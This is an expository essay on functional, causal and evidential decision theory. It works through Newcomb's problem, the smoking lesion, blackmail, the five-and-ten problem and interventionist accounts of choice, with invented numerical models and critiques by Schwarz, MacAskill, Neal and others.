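Suppose calculators in Paris and Tokyo both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither causes the other's answer, but if the sum had been different, both would have shown a different answer. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both subjunctively depend on that function. They don't require a common cause, and would say the same of calculators that humans and aliens had built independently on opposite sides of the universe.

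Causal dependence is a special case. If a clerk in Paris copies down the answer from her calculator, her note depends on the sum because it depends on the calculator. Mere correlation doesn't count. Both calculators might happen to be pink, but if the clerk had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The dependence can be imperfect. A cosmic ray might corrupt one display, but seeing 7336 on one calculator is still a good reason to expect it on the other.

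When an agent decides, she also computes a function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A predictor with a good model of her computes the same function, or one close to it. On this view, the agent and the model are like the two calculators.

### Supposing a different output

FDT borrows the idea of an intervention from causal models but applies it to a different variable. Let V be the value of the outcome, and let F be the output of the agent's decision function on her present inputs. The two theories choose the act a with the highest value of

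- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(F = a)).

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to both the agent's act and the forecast, so setting F to "one box" makes it very likely that the box contains the million. Levinstein and Soares sum this up as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

Yesterday's forecast is different in the imagined case, so the supposition backtracks in Gallow's broad sense. But unlike Beth, who asked what must have led Smith to jump, an FDT agent doesn't ask what led to the new output, and she infers nothing from it about her upbringing or genes.

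This is why she smokes in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the lesion makes people like smoking, so it determines which of two decision functions someone runs. Supposing that one of these functions returned a different act doesn't change which one she runs, so her chance of having the lesion stays the same.

FDT can also recommend taking both boxes if the predictor is crude enough. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on how she decides. An agent who followed Horgan in holding the predictor's success fixed would take one box.

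### A game against an exact copy

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, you and your copy sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. You care only about your own payoff:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under CDT you defect, because your choice doesn't affect the copy's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so you both get $1,000. Under FDT you consider each possible output of the function you both run. If it outputs "cooperate", you both get $1,000,000, and if it outputs "defect", you both get $1,000, so you cooperate. EDT also recommends cooperating, because your cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

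The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this case shows that CDT is wrong. In his version, you are a deterministic computer program, and your copy receives identical inputs in a room too far away for any signal to arrive in time. Each room has a whiteboard. If you want certain words to appear on the copy's whiteboard, you only have to write them on yours.

The case is less clear when the inputs differ. Suppose a light in your room shows that the copy has already chosen, but the copy saw no such light. You and the copy are then running the same program on different inputs, and it might respond differently to each. To apply FDT, you would need to know how the program's output on one input is related to its output on the other.

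### Too many correlations or too few

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the faults of EDT and CDT to what each theory has an agent imagine. EDT uses conditionals as counterfactuals, so it preserves every correlation between an act and the world.

Suppose an agent must choose between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, with an expected result of about −$900. So she takes the $1, and her belief turns out to be correct.

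In another example, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains in the letter that they send it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the evidence is conclusive even if she knows her own motives perfectly. But paying can't remove termites. If t is the chance of termites, someone who pays when she gets such a letter loses $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, while someone who refuses loses $1,000,000 × t. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing. The FDT agent thinks that a different decision might have changed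 whether the letter came, but not whether the house had termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has the opposite fault because it relies on impossible interventions. Someone who takes both boxes and says he would have got nothing by taking one is imagining the predictor making a mistake, even if the predictor is perfect. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336.

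Levinstein and Soares develop the point with a case from Arif Ahmed. Death, who predicts you perfectly, has already chosen the city where he will wait for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and you live only if you avoid him. Surviving is worth $1,000 to you. For $1, you can buy a coin whose toss even Death can't predict and use it to choose the city.

You are certain to die without the coin and have an even chance of surviving with it. But CDT treats Death's location as independent of your choice. If your probability that he is in Damascus is q, going to Aleppo seems to be worth $1,000 × q and staying seems to be worth $1,000 × (1 − q). One of these is always at least $500, while the coin is worth only $499, so if you follow CDT, you don't buy it. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would turn the coin down.

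In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the calculator comparison. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine your decision function returning "one box", not your body disobeying it. If the prediction stays the same, the predictor is wrong. For the exact copy, a follower of Lewis could suppose that a small miracle affects one machine and not the other. That breaks a law of nature but not of arithmetic, so calling the case "impossible" seems too strong. One can still ask why someone should base a choice on a case she is certain won't occur.

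### An output the function could not have

FDT's own supposition is harder to defend in this respect. A fixed function has only one output for a given input. If the agent's function returns "one box", then any counterfactual that begins "if it had returned 'two boxes'" is a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent could not be true. On Lewis's theory, all counterpossibles are trivially true. It would be true both that the agent would have got $1,000 and that she would have got a million, so these counterfactuals could not help her choose.

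Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. The comparison is fair for an agent who is still deliberating, since she doesn't yet know what her function returns, but it is less helpful once she has worked that out.

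Schwarz raises two more specific problems. First, when mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's supposition works like that, everything would be true if the function returned a different output. Second, an agent who remains certain of basic arithmetic is certain of facts that entail the function's real output, so she can't also be certain of a different output without breaking the rules of probability.

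Suppose FDT returns one act in problem P and another in problem P′. He also asks whether supposing a different output for P would change the output for P′. If it would, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other.

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* answers the worry about probability by distinguishing the logical terms an agent uses from those we use to describe her. To suppose an impossibility, the agent considers a different interpretation of her own terms, and her probabilities can still obey the ordinary rules as we state them. Kocurek grants that only some interpretations are reasonable and that context must determine which. The account therefore shows that the supposition can be coherent, but it does not yet show what a predictor would have forecast.

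Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the function. She can then set F to a new value as in any other intervention. But no one has a general way of finding the right graph. We can find causal arrows experimentally by changing one thing and watching another, but we can't change what two numbers add up to. Yudkowsky and Soares say this may be the largest open problem for the theory.

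### Being a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose anything impossible, when she could suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which might easily have been true. Kocurek develops this idea by distinguishing two readings of "my decision algorithm". The phrase can refer to the function that I actually run, or to whichever function I would be running in the counterfactual situation. On the second reading, my decision algorithm could have returned a different act, because I could have had a different algorithm.

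Kocurek thinks this reading is enough to produce FDT's verdicts on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. It also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they use. But a computer program that has read its own source code, and is certain it would run that code whatever the output, would still need the counterpossible.

The two readings can give different advice, though. If you had been a different kind of agent, a predictor who scans you would have scanned that kind of agent and made a different forecast. But suppose you are playing the prisoner's dilemma against an alien who arrived at your decision function independently. If you had been running another function, the alien would still have been running the one you actually run. Kocurek's second reading then gives you no reason to cooperate, but Yudkowsky and Soares's version gives you one. The second reading is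 much closer to backtracking, because under it you would already have been a different sort of person before the forecast.

### The five-and-ten problem

Programmers might hope to avoid counterpossibles by having an agent prove ordinary "if … then" statements about its own program. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows the rules and its own code. It looks for a proof of a pair of statements of this form:

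If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y.

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of a pair of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y", with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes the $10. To see why this isn't safe, let S be the pair with x = 5 and y = 0.

1. If the program finds a proof of S, its code makes it take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
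3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false.
4. So if the program can prove S, then S is true. The program can prove this much about itself.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So the program proves S and takes the $5, provided that it searches for long enough.

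Everything the program proved is true in the logician's sense, including the material conditional "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing." But the counterfactual "if it had taken the $10, it would have got nothing" is false. The program rejects the $10 because it proved the material conditional, which is true only because the program rejects the $10.

One repair has the program first search for a proof that it won't take a particular bill, and take that bill if it finds one. Suppose it could prove that it would get $0 by taking the $10. It can also prove from the rules that it would get $10, and together these prove that it won't take the $10. If the first search is thorough enough to find this proof, the program takes the $10, so it has proved something false. A system that proves only truths can't do that, so it can't prove that taking the $10 would get it $0. The drawback is that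 the program would do something terrible simply because it had proved that it wouldn't.

Another repair is to make the program act at random occasionally, so that it never rules out taking either bill. This runs into the cosmic ray problem. If the program takes the $10 only when it acts at random, all its evidence about taking the $10 comes from those occasions, which may be unusual. FDT avoids the trap if the agent has a graph on which taking the $10 yields $10, but then whoever supplied the graph has already settled what would happen if the agent took the $10.

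### Which processes compute the same function

Drawing the graph requires deciding which processes depend on the agent's function. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if its meaning is reversed abroad. MacAskill thinks that only our interpretation of the symbols settles which is true. If so, only interpretation settles whether a predictor ran your algorithm, and FDT gives no definite advice.

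Defenders can reply that the dependence doesn't require matching symbols. If you know what one calculator shows, you know what the other shows, and both would show something else if the sum were different. That seems to answer this example, but it doesn't answer the general worry, because a complicated enough translation could match almost any process to almost any other. A full theory would have to exclude translations that do all the computing themselves.

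MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose that some feature of people's brains makes them take one box and also, by a purely physical process, causes money to appear in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone notices the feature and puts the money in the box. We can make this person gradually more sophisticated until she is a full predictor, and at some point FDT's recommendation has to change. MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change in the setup could matter so much.

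Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs a theory of how similar two algorithms are, so that a decent but imperfect model of you still varies with your choice. If dependence comes in degrees, FDT's advice can switch where the expected values cross, as EDT's does when a predictor becomes less reliable. But they offer no way to measure these degrees. They also allow that Death might look up your location in a reliable appointment book without modelling you. This makes it harder to say which things vary with your choice, since someone could describe a gene that reliably matched people's choices as a kind of book.

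*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends the theory by arguing that one-boxing must be right once we assume that the agent and the predictor are subjunctively dependent, but MacAskill objects to that assumption.

### When the function reaches too far

Schwarz thinks that FDT has agents consider too much, because when they consider choosing differently, they suppose that the theory's output changes for everyone who follows it. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might never have been born, so if he follows FDT, he has them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents live much worse lives in this case than CDT agents.

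A defender could answer that a CDT agent in this story lives well only because his father didn't share his theory. That is a fair point about the family as a whole, but it doesn't help the son much, because he already exists and is about to make himself miserable.

FDT treats blackmail in the same way. A blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage and demands $1,000, but she threatens only people she expects to pay. The FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat, because if its decision function returned "refuse", it would probably never have been threatened. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than 0.1 percent of the people who would refuse.

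Schwarz considers a version of the blackmail case where the victim can escape ruin for $1, and thinks it would be insane not to pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", he writes. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT agents end up better off, and Schwarz agrees that people known to refuse will face fewer threats. But he says someone who has already received a threat does better by paying. An engineer who wanted an agent that resists blackmail could also build one that follows CDT and is too proud to give in.

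### Options for an agent with one possible choice

If the agent's function has only one possible output, it isn't obvious what it means for her to have options. In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, Chris Leong discusses a student with an exam on Friday who reasons that the result is already fixed, so she may as well go to the beach. Leong answers that the result is fixed partly because her choice is. In what he calls raw reality, there is one choice and one result. She has options only once we add other courses of events to compare with the real one.

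Leong argues that these alternatives needn't share the actual past, since we construct them. If we change only the choice, we get someone who is the kind of person to turn left until the last moment, then inexplicably turns right. Leong prefers to revise the past so that the whole history is consistent. We reason backward to construct the alternative, but causes still come before effects within it, so taking one box doesn't require backward causation.

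Leong's *Decisions* (2022) compares this to someone outside the universe choosing between complete histories. If the predictor is perfect, the agent takes one box containing a million in one history, and takes both boxes and finds no million in the other. The outsider prefers the first. Leong gives the same answer when the boxes are transparent, because the million you see is in the actual history and needn't be in the other.

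Consistency alone doesn't support taking one box against a fallible predictor. If Dorr is right, there are lawful histories where the past differs only microscopically and the forecast stays the same. Leong traces all the consequences of a choice backward because he sees no obvious way to trace only some. But tracing them all could also change the gene in the smoking lesion problem. FDT offers a way to stop partway, by changing only what depends on the decision function, if we can say what depends on it.

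Carlsmith accepts that no one can change the past but thinks we can sometimes control it in a non-causal sense. Suppose a program's state on Monday already settles what it will do on Friday. By choosing on Friday, the program decides what its Monday state will always have led to, without altering that state. He points out that in a deterministic world the future is fixed too, and we still think we control it by choosing.

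A defender of CDT will reply that our choices cause the future and not the past. Carlsmith agrees, but he doubts this difference matters as much as CDT assumes. He imagines playing Newcomb's game repeatedly with toy money and finding the box full every time he takes only that box, whatever tricks he tries. He would then expect the same result with real money.

He is much less confident about ordinary life. Someone might vote in the hope that similar people elsewhere will then turn out to have voted too. But few people use decision theory to decide whether to vote, and the more her choice depends on such reasoning, the less evidence it gives her about their choices.

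## One predictor under four readings

To suppose that you take one box, we can condition on the act, intervene on it, change the decision procedure behind it, or backtrack to whatever would have led to it. A small model of Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on this. It is an illustration made for this text, with invented figures:

- You are disposed to take one box with probability 0.5, and otherwise to take both.
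- You act as you are disposed with probability 0.99. The rest of the time, you slip and do the opposite.
- The predictor reads your disposition correctly with probability 0.95. She puts the million in the opaque box if she thinks you are disposed to take only that box.

Slips and misreadings are independent of each other. In the graph, arrows run from your disposition to your act and to the forecast, but no arrow connects the act and the forecast.

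### Conditioning and intervening

EDT conditions on the act. The two dispositions are equally common, so if you take one box, you have a one-boxing disposition with probability 0.99. The chance that the box is full is then

- 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941 if you take one box, and
- 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059 if you take both.

Taking one box is worth $941,000, and taking both is worth $59,000 + $1,000 = $60,000.

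CDT intervenes on the act, which leaves your disposition unchanged. The chance that the box is full is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 for either act, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

We can intervene on the disposition as a stand-in for FDT's supposition. If we set it to one-boxing, the predictor fills the box with probability 0.95, which is worth $950,000. There is also a 1 percent chance that you slip and take the extra $1,000, which adds $10, for an expected total of $950,010. If we set it to two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.05 and you take the extra $1,000 with probability 0.99, for an expected total of $50,000 + $990 = $50,990.

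A disposition is only a rough substitute for the output of a decision function. Changing a disposition is an ordinary causal change, so a CDT agent who could choose a disposition before meeting the predictor would get the same figures. The model therefore leaves out the most disputed question about FDT, whether you can still reason this way after the predictor has made her forecast.

### Looking back at an empty box

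The backtracking reading depends on what actually happened. Suppose you were disposed to take both boxes, did so, and got $1,000 because the predictor had correctly predicted your choice. What would have happened if you had taken one box?

We keep the equations and let the background change. Let your disposition change with weight 0.2 and let a slip occur with weight 0.01, and assume that the predictor would still have read you correctly. You could then have taken one box in two ways:

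- You were disposed to take one box and didn't slip, which has weight 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. The predictor would have filled the box.
- You were disposed to take both and slipped, which has weight 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The predictor would have left it empty.

If you had taken one box, it would have been full with probability 0.198/(0.198 + 0.008), or about 0.96. If we swap the two weights, so that a slip is the easier change, the probability falls to about 0.04. If we give a change of disposition no weight, you could only have taken one box by a slip, and the box would certainly have been empty. We get the same answer by intervening on your act and holding the facts of the case fixed.

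### Before the facts are in

While you are still deciding, you don't know how you are disposed, whether you will slip, or whether the predictor has read you correctly. You can't start from the case where you end up with $1,000, because that would assume you take both boxes. You have to weight every case by how likely you think it is. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, similarly describe the value of an act in CDT as the agent's unconditional expectation of what the act would actually yield. A backtracker can take the same kind of average using different counterfactuals.

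As in the smoking lesion problem, let q be the chance of a different background, here the other disposition, if someone who acts true to type had acted differently. Anyone who slips would again have had the same disposition either way. In the case above, q is about 0.96. Then

- Pr(one box > full) = 0.5 + 0.4455q, and
- Pr(both boxes > full) = 0.5 − 0.4455q.

The figure 0.4455 is 0.495 × 0.9. There is a 0.495 chance that you are disposed to take both boxes and will do so. In that case, a change of disposition would raise the chance of a full box from 0.05 to 0.95, a difference of 0.9. The calculation is symmetric for someone who will take one box.

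| Reading | What changes when we suppose a different act | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | Disposition or slip, in proportion to how common they are | $941,000 | $60,000 |
| Intervening on the act | Only the link from disposition to act | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Intervening on the disposition | The disposition | $950,010 | $50,990 |
| Backtracking, q = 0.96 | Usually the disposition | about $928,000 | about $73,000 |
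| Backtracking, q = 0.04 | Usually a slip | about $517,000 | about $484,000 |

All the readings in the table have the same boxes and the same predictor accuracy. They differ in which variable we change to account for a different act. If we change the disposition, the forecast changes too, but if we change the link between disposition and act, the forecast stays the same.

Because the prize is so large, taking one box comes out ahead whenever q is above about 0.0011. So even a backtracker who thinks a slip would almost always have been the explanation will take one box, unless she almost entirely rules out a change of disposition.

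### The same statistics from another predictor

Now suppose the predictor knows only which of two equally large towns you come from. In the first town, 95 percent of people are disposed to take one box, and in the second, 95 percent are disposed to take both. She predicts that everyone from the first town will take one box and everyone from the second will take both.

Her forecast still matches your disposition 95 percent of the time, and every other frequency is the same as before. Conditioning and intervening on the act therefore each give the same values as before. But if we intervene on your disposition, your town and the forecast stay the same. A one-boxing disposition is now worth $500,010 and a two-boxing one $500,990. The backtracker must now also decide whether you would have come from the other town or been an exception in your own.

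An FDT agent therefore can't decide what to do from records of past games alone. She also needs to know how the predictor makes the forecast, as with the predictor who looked only at eye colour.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* uses this difference to compare decision theories. It imagines a policymaker who can get everyone to follow a given theory, perhaps through education, and it ranks theories by the average payoff that would result. If x is the small prize and z the large one, the average payoff is

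x × Pr(takes both boxes) + z × Pr(forecast of one box).

If the predictor is accurate enough, everyone takes one box under EDT, while everyone takes both under CDT. Let Δ be how much switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-box forecast. CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. If we treat the dispositions in our model as theories, Δ is 0.9 for the predictor who reads people's dispositions, so EDT does better there. Δ is 0 for the predictor who only knows people's towns, so CDT does better in that case.

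The paper also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT when people have correct beliefs about the relevant averages and their theory affects their payoff only through their act. The second condition holds in the smoking lesion problem, as the paper models it, but not in Newcomb's problem if people's theory affects the forecast. A theory that prescribes randomising might do better than both CDT and EDT there, if a small chance of taking both boxes barely affected the forecast.

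This is a clear way to decide which theory to teach people before they meet the predictor. But like the golf swing analogy, it doesn't settle what someone should do once the predictor has made her forecast.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested an infra-Bayesian program on a predictor of the first kind. Infra-Bayesian agents can leave some uncertainties without probabilities, and they choose the policy with the best worst case. One box held $1. The other was opaque and held $10 if the predictor forecast that the program would take one box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor read the program's probability p of taking one box, and with accuracy α it forecast one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p from 0 to 1 adds 10(2α − 1) dollars to the expected winnings from the opaque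 box and gives up the $1 in the other, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The program chose the best policy at every accuracy.

However, Aryal and colleagues had given the program the payoffs, the forecast's accuracy and how the forecast depended on the program's policy. The program had nothing to learn, and any program that compared whole policies using the same information would have made the same choices.

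### Forecasting from statistics

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the debate has lasted so long because people don't picture how the predictor works. On his view, CDT gives the right answer once we do, but that answer isn't always to take both boxes.

A predictor could work today by sorting people into groups using facts like their education, height and brain volume. She would need to know how people in each group choose when real money is at stake. Asking them wouldn't be reliable, so Neal imagines her staging games for a sample of people and bribing others to vouch for her accuracy. Because people's choices might depend on how accurate they think she is, she would have to repeat the exercise until she could achieve the accuracy she advertised.

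Suppose 80 percent of people belong to a group where only 5 percent take one box, and the rest belong to a group where 55 percent do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in a person's group, she correctly forecasts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. If she also forecasts one box for a random 14 percent of the first group, she correctly forecasts 77 percent of each. This accuracy is far above the threshold at which EDT recommends taking one box.

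It is harder to make sure that the predictor's accuracy still applies to you, given everything you know about yourself. Viger, Hoefer and Viger tell a story in which a philosophy student takes both boxes on a game show and finds the opaque one empty. The predictor had asked only whether she was a philosophy student. Neal points out that the student knows what her classmates think of one-boxing, so she can work out that the box is empty before she chooses. Taking both is then the rational choice even under EDT.

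A predictor who uses groups therefore poses a real Newcomb problem only to people who don't know their group, or who know too little about how it tends to choose. Neal shows that such ignorance can be enough, even for someone who knows private facts that the predictor doesn't. But real players know a lot about themselves. If you have just thought of an unusual argument for taking both boxes, you may doubt that statistics about your group are good evidence about you. Neal accepts that we can't be sure such a game would work in practice, but says we only need to be able to imagine it.

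The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came close to running a real version of Newcomb's problem in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions, and that 92 percent of people who took one box had found the larger prize, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. The program did not exist, and the prizes were worth only about a dollar. But Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70 percent of the choices from the earlier answers. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

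### One forecast for everybody

Neal describes an impersonal version of the problem to show why he would take both boxes against such a predictor. In this version, the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. She fills everyone's box if most people would take one box, and nobody's if most would take both. You know that 80 percent of people would make the same choice, but not which choice.

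If you see yourself as typical and start out thinking that either majority is equally likely, your own choice is evidence about everyone else's. If you take one box, the probability that most people do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But everyone in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. This means one-boxers can't defend their choice by claiming that they end up richer than two-boxers in the same game.

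She could reply that if we played the game in many populations, one-boxers would be richer on average, because more of them would come from populations where the boxes were full. Neal discusses similar averages for the prisoner's dilemma and answers that you have no control over which group you belong to. That seems right about causal control, but a defender of EDT denies that causal control is needed. The example is more useful for showing that one-boxers can have higher average winnings even if no one-boxer does better than a two-boxer playing alongside her.

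Neal thinks elections have the same structure, and gives an example where EDT's recommendation is hard to accept. Suppose you are a conscientious person who supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. If you vote, that is evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, which is bad news for your candidate. Under EDT, you should therefore stay home, even though your own vote could only help.

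Neal then extends the argument to forecasts about individuals. In a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, the predictor might use church membership, library records or bowling scores. You don't know which of these the predictor uses, or how any of them is connected to your choice. Neal thinks you should take both boxes anyway, because doing so gets you $1,000 more whatever the connection is. Someone who backtracks will accept this only if her disposition could have been different without changing the church records. If she thinks the records would have been different too, she still has her original reason to take one box.

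### Forecasting by simulation

Neal argues that a predictor couldn't be right 99.99 percent of the time using statistics alone and would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail, because someone's choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks. This seems too strong for people who have defended the same answer for decades. But those people could usually guess the prediction themselves, so they wouldn't face a proper Newcomb problem.

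He assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. While you are deciding, you then can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. If you are the person, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With an even chance of being either, the causal advantage of taking one box is

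0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

So CDT recommends taking one box, without any backtracking. Your choice may be the one that causes the forecast.

The argument works only if the simulation cares about what the real person gets. If each of you cared only about your own winnings, the simulation would have nothing to gain, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre between two people with nearly identical thoughts. The argument also fails if simulations aren't conscious, since you would then know that you are the real person. FDT recommends taking one box in either case, because it requires only that the simulation and the person compute the same function.

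If the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice, the best policy is to randomise, taking one box with probability 0.99983. This earns about eight cents more on average than always taking one box. The gain is possible because the person and the simulations don't have to make the same choice, so the person can occasionally take both boxes while most of the simulations take one.

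Nobody can simulate a human this closely, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. An AI program on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to copy. A predictor could run the copy on a faster machine with identical inputs and predict the program perfectly. But Neal doubts that his answer for humans carries over, because it isn't clear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

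## Whether a choice can be cut off from its causes

A predictor can foresee a choice only because it has causes, such as an upbringing, a home town or a program the predictor can copy. When we intervene on an act in a causal model, we ignore these causes and treat the act as though it had none. An agent who tells herself that the past is settled and only her choice is open does much the same, even if she knows that her choice has causes. The two views of choice disagree most about whether she is entitled to reason this way.

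### Choosing as intervening

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is misplaced. Both sides could use the same rule of choosing whatever has the best expected outcome given that you choose it. But one-boxers condition on the act itself, while two-boxers condition on a separate event that causes it.

We can add such an event to the earlier model, in which the predictor reads your disposition. Suppose your decision is another cause of your act. It can make you take one box, make you take both, or leave the act to your disposition. Suppose also that nothing in the model influences the decision, and that the decision affects only your act. Then deciding to take one box is no evidence about your disposition or the forecast. The chance that the box is full stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.941, so taking both boxes has the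 higher expected utility by EDT's own formula.

*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2016) extends this proposal to stranger cases, with crystal balls and time travellers. According to *Decision and Intervention* (Stern 2019), Glymour and Meek themselves take no stand on whether agents should see their choices as interventions. Pearl thinks agents always should, and regards this as common sense.

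Stern thinks that whether a choice can be cut off from its causes depends on the case. If the forecast would match the act in every possible situation, the decision can't be a separate cause of the act, because a separate cause would sometimes make the act differ from the forecast. Intervening may be impossible even if the predictor is fallible. For example, she might err 5 percent of the time, but only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. You don't control the air pressure, so your decision doesn't cause her errors. Stern recommends taking one box in both cases.

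A choice can also be independent of some of its possible causes but not others. In Stern's example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, and a weird obsession with Halloween leads children both to have yellowish skin and to be ostracised. Moriah knows that her decision has nothing to do with her iron levels, so she can ignore the correlation with fatigue. But she may have the obsession, and it may be influencing her decision, so she can't as easily ignore the correlation with being ostracised.

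A two-boxer could reply that only interventions are genuine choices. As Stern describes this reply in *The Chances of Choices*, you may be nearly certain that you aren't intervening, but the rules of rational choice apply only if you are, so you should choose as though you were.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, gives two good reasons to reject the view that choices are interventions. First, a robot whose program fully determines what it does still faces decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to build such agents. Second, random electrical fluctuations in your muscles might sometimes make you reach for one box. These would count as interventions in the technical sense, but they aren't choices of yours.

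Schwarz adds that CDT doesn't need interventions. Lewis's version favours taking both boxes even if the choice is fully caused, because it gives each hypothesis about the box's contents the same weight when evaluating either act. So a two-boxer can admit that her choice has causes. But she still has to explain why her choice shouldn't change those weights, given that it is evidence about what is in the box.

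### Deliberation before decision

Huw Price and Alison Fernandes offer a reason why a deliberating agent can usually ignore such evidence. In Price's view, as Fernandes presents it, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to get B. While deliberating, the agent has to regard her act as the product of her deliberation alone, which removes its correlations with earlier events. Price later traced this to agents' special authority over their own decisions, which means they can always decide otherwise, whatever the evidence about what they will do. Fernandes thinks that such accounts rely on an unexplained ability to believe at will.

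Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, tries to reach a similar result without assuming anything about causes. She proposes that A causes B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper when

- deciding on an option is good evidence that it will come about,
- the agent's evidence leaves open which option she will decide on, and
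- her evidence also leaves open whether the outcome she is aiming at obtains.

Her example is Tamsin, who takes her umbrella whenever she sees rain, so her decision to take it is normally good evidence of rain. Now suppose she decides to take the umbrella in order to make it rain. If she has looked outside, she already knows whether it is raining, so her deliberation isn't proper. If she hasn't looked, nothing connects her decision with the weather, and even her housemate shouldn't infer anything about the weather from it.

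Fernandes generalises from this case:

1. When a decision is reliably correlated with an earlier event, the correlation runs through some state of the agent while she deliberates, such as a perception or a desire.
2. That state is part of her evidence, so it already tells her about the earlier event.
3. If it settles whether the event happened, she can't properly deliberate for the sake of that event.
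4. If she isn't in such a state, there is no reason to expect the correlation to hold.
5. So when she deliberates properly, her decision isn't good evidence of any past outcome she seeks.

The future is different because no such state lies between the decision and its results. The umbrella connects Tamsin's decision to her staying dry, and she can't observe it doing so before she decides.

The argument relies on deliberation coming before decision, which Fernandes explains by an asymmetry of evidence. We have memories of the past but nothing like memories of the future. If Tamsin remembers what she decided, she has nothing left to deliberate about, but she has no memory of decisions she hasn't made yet. Fernandes suggests that Albert's hypothesis of a low-entropy beginning explains why there are records of the past but not of the future.

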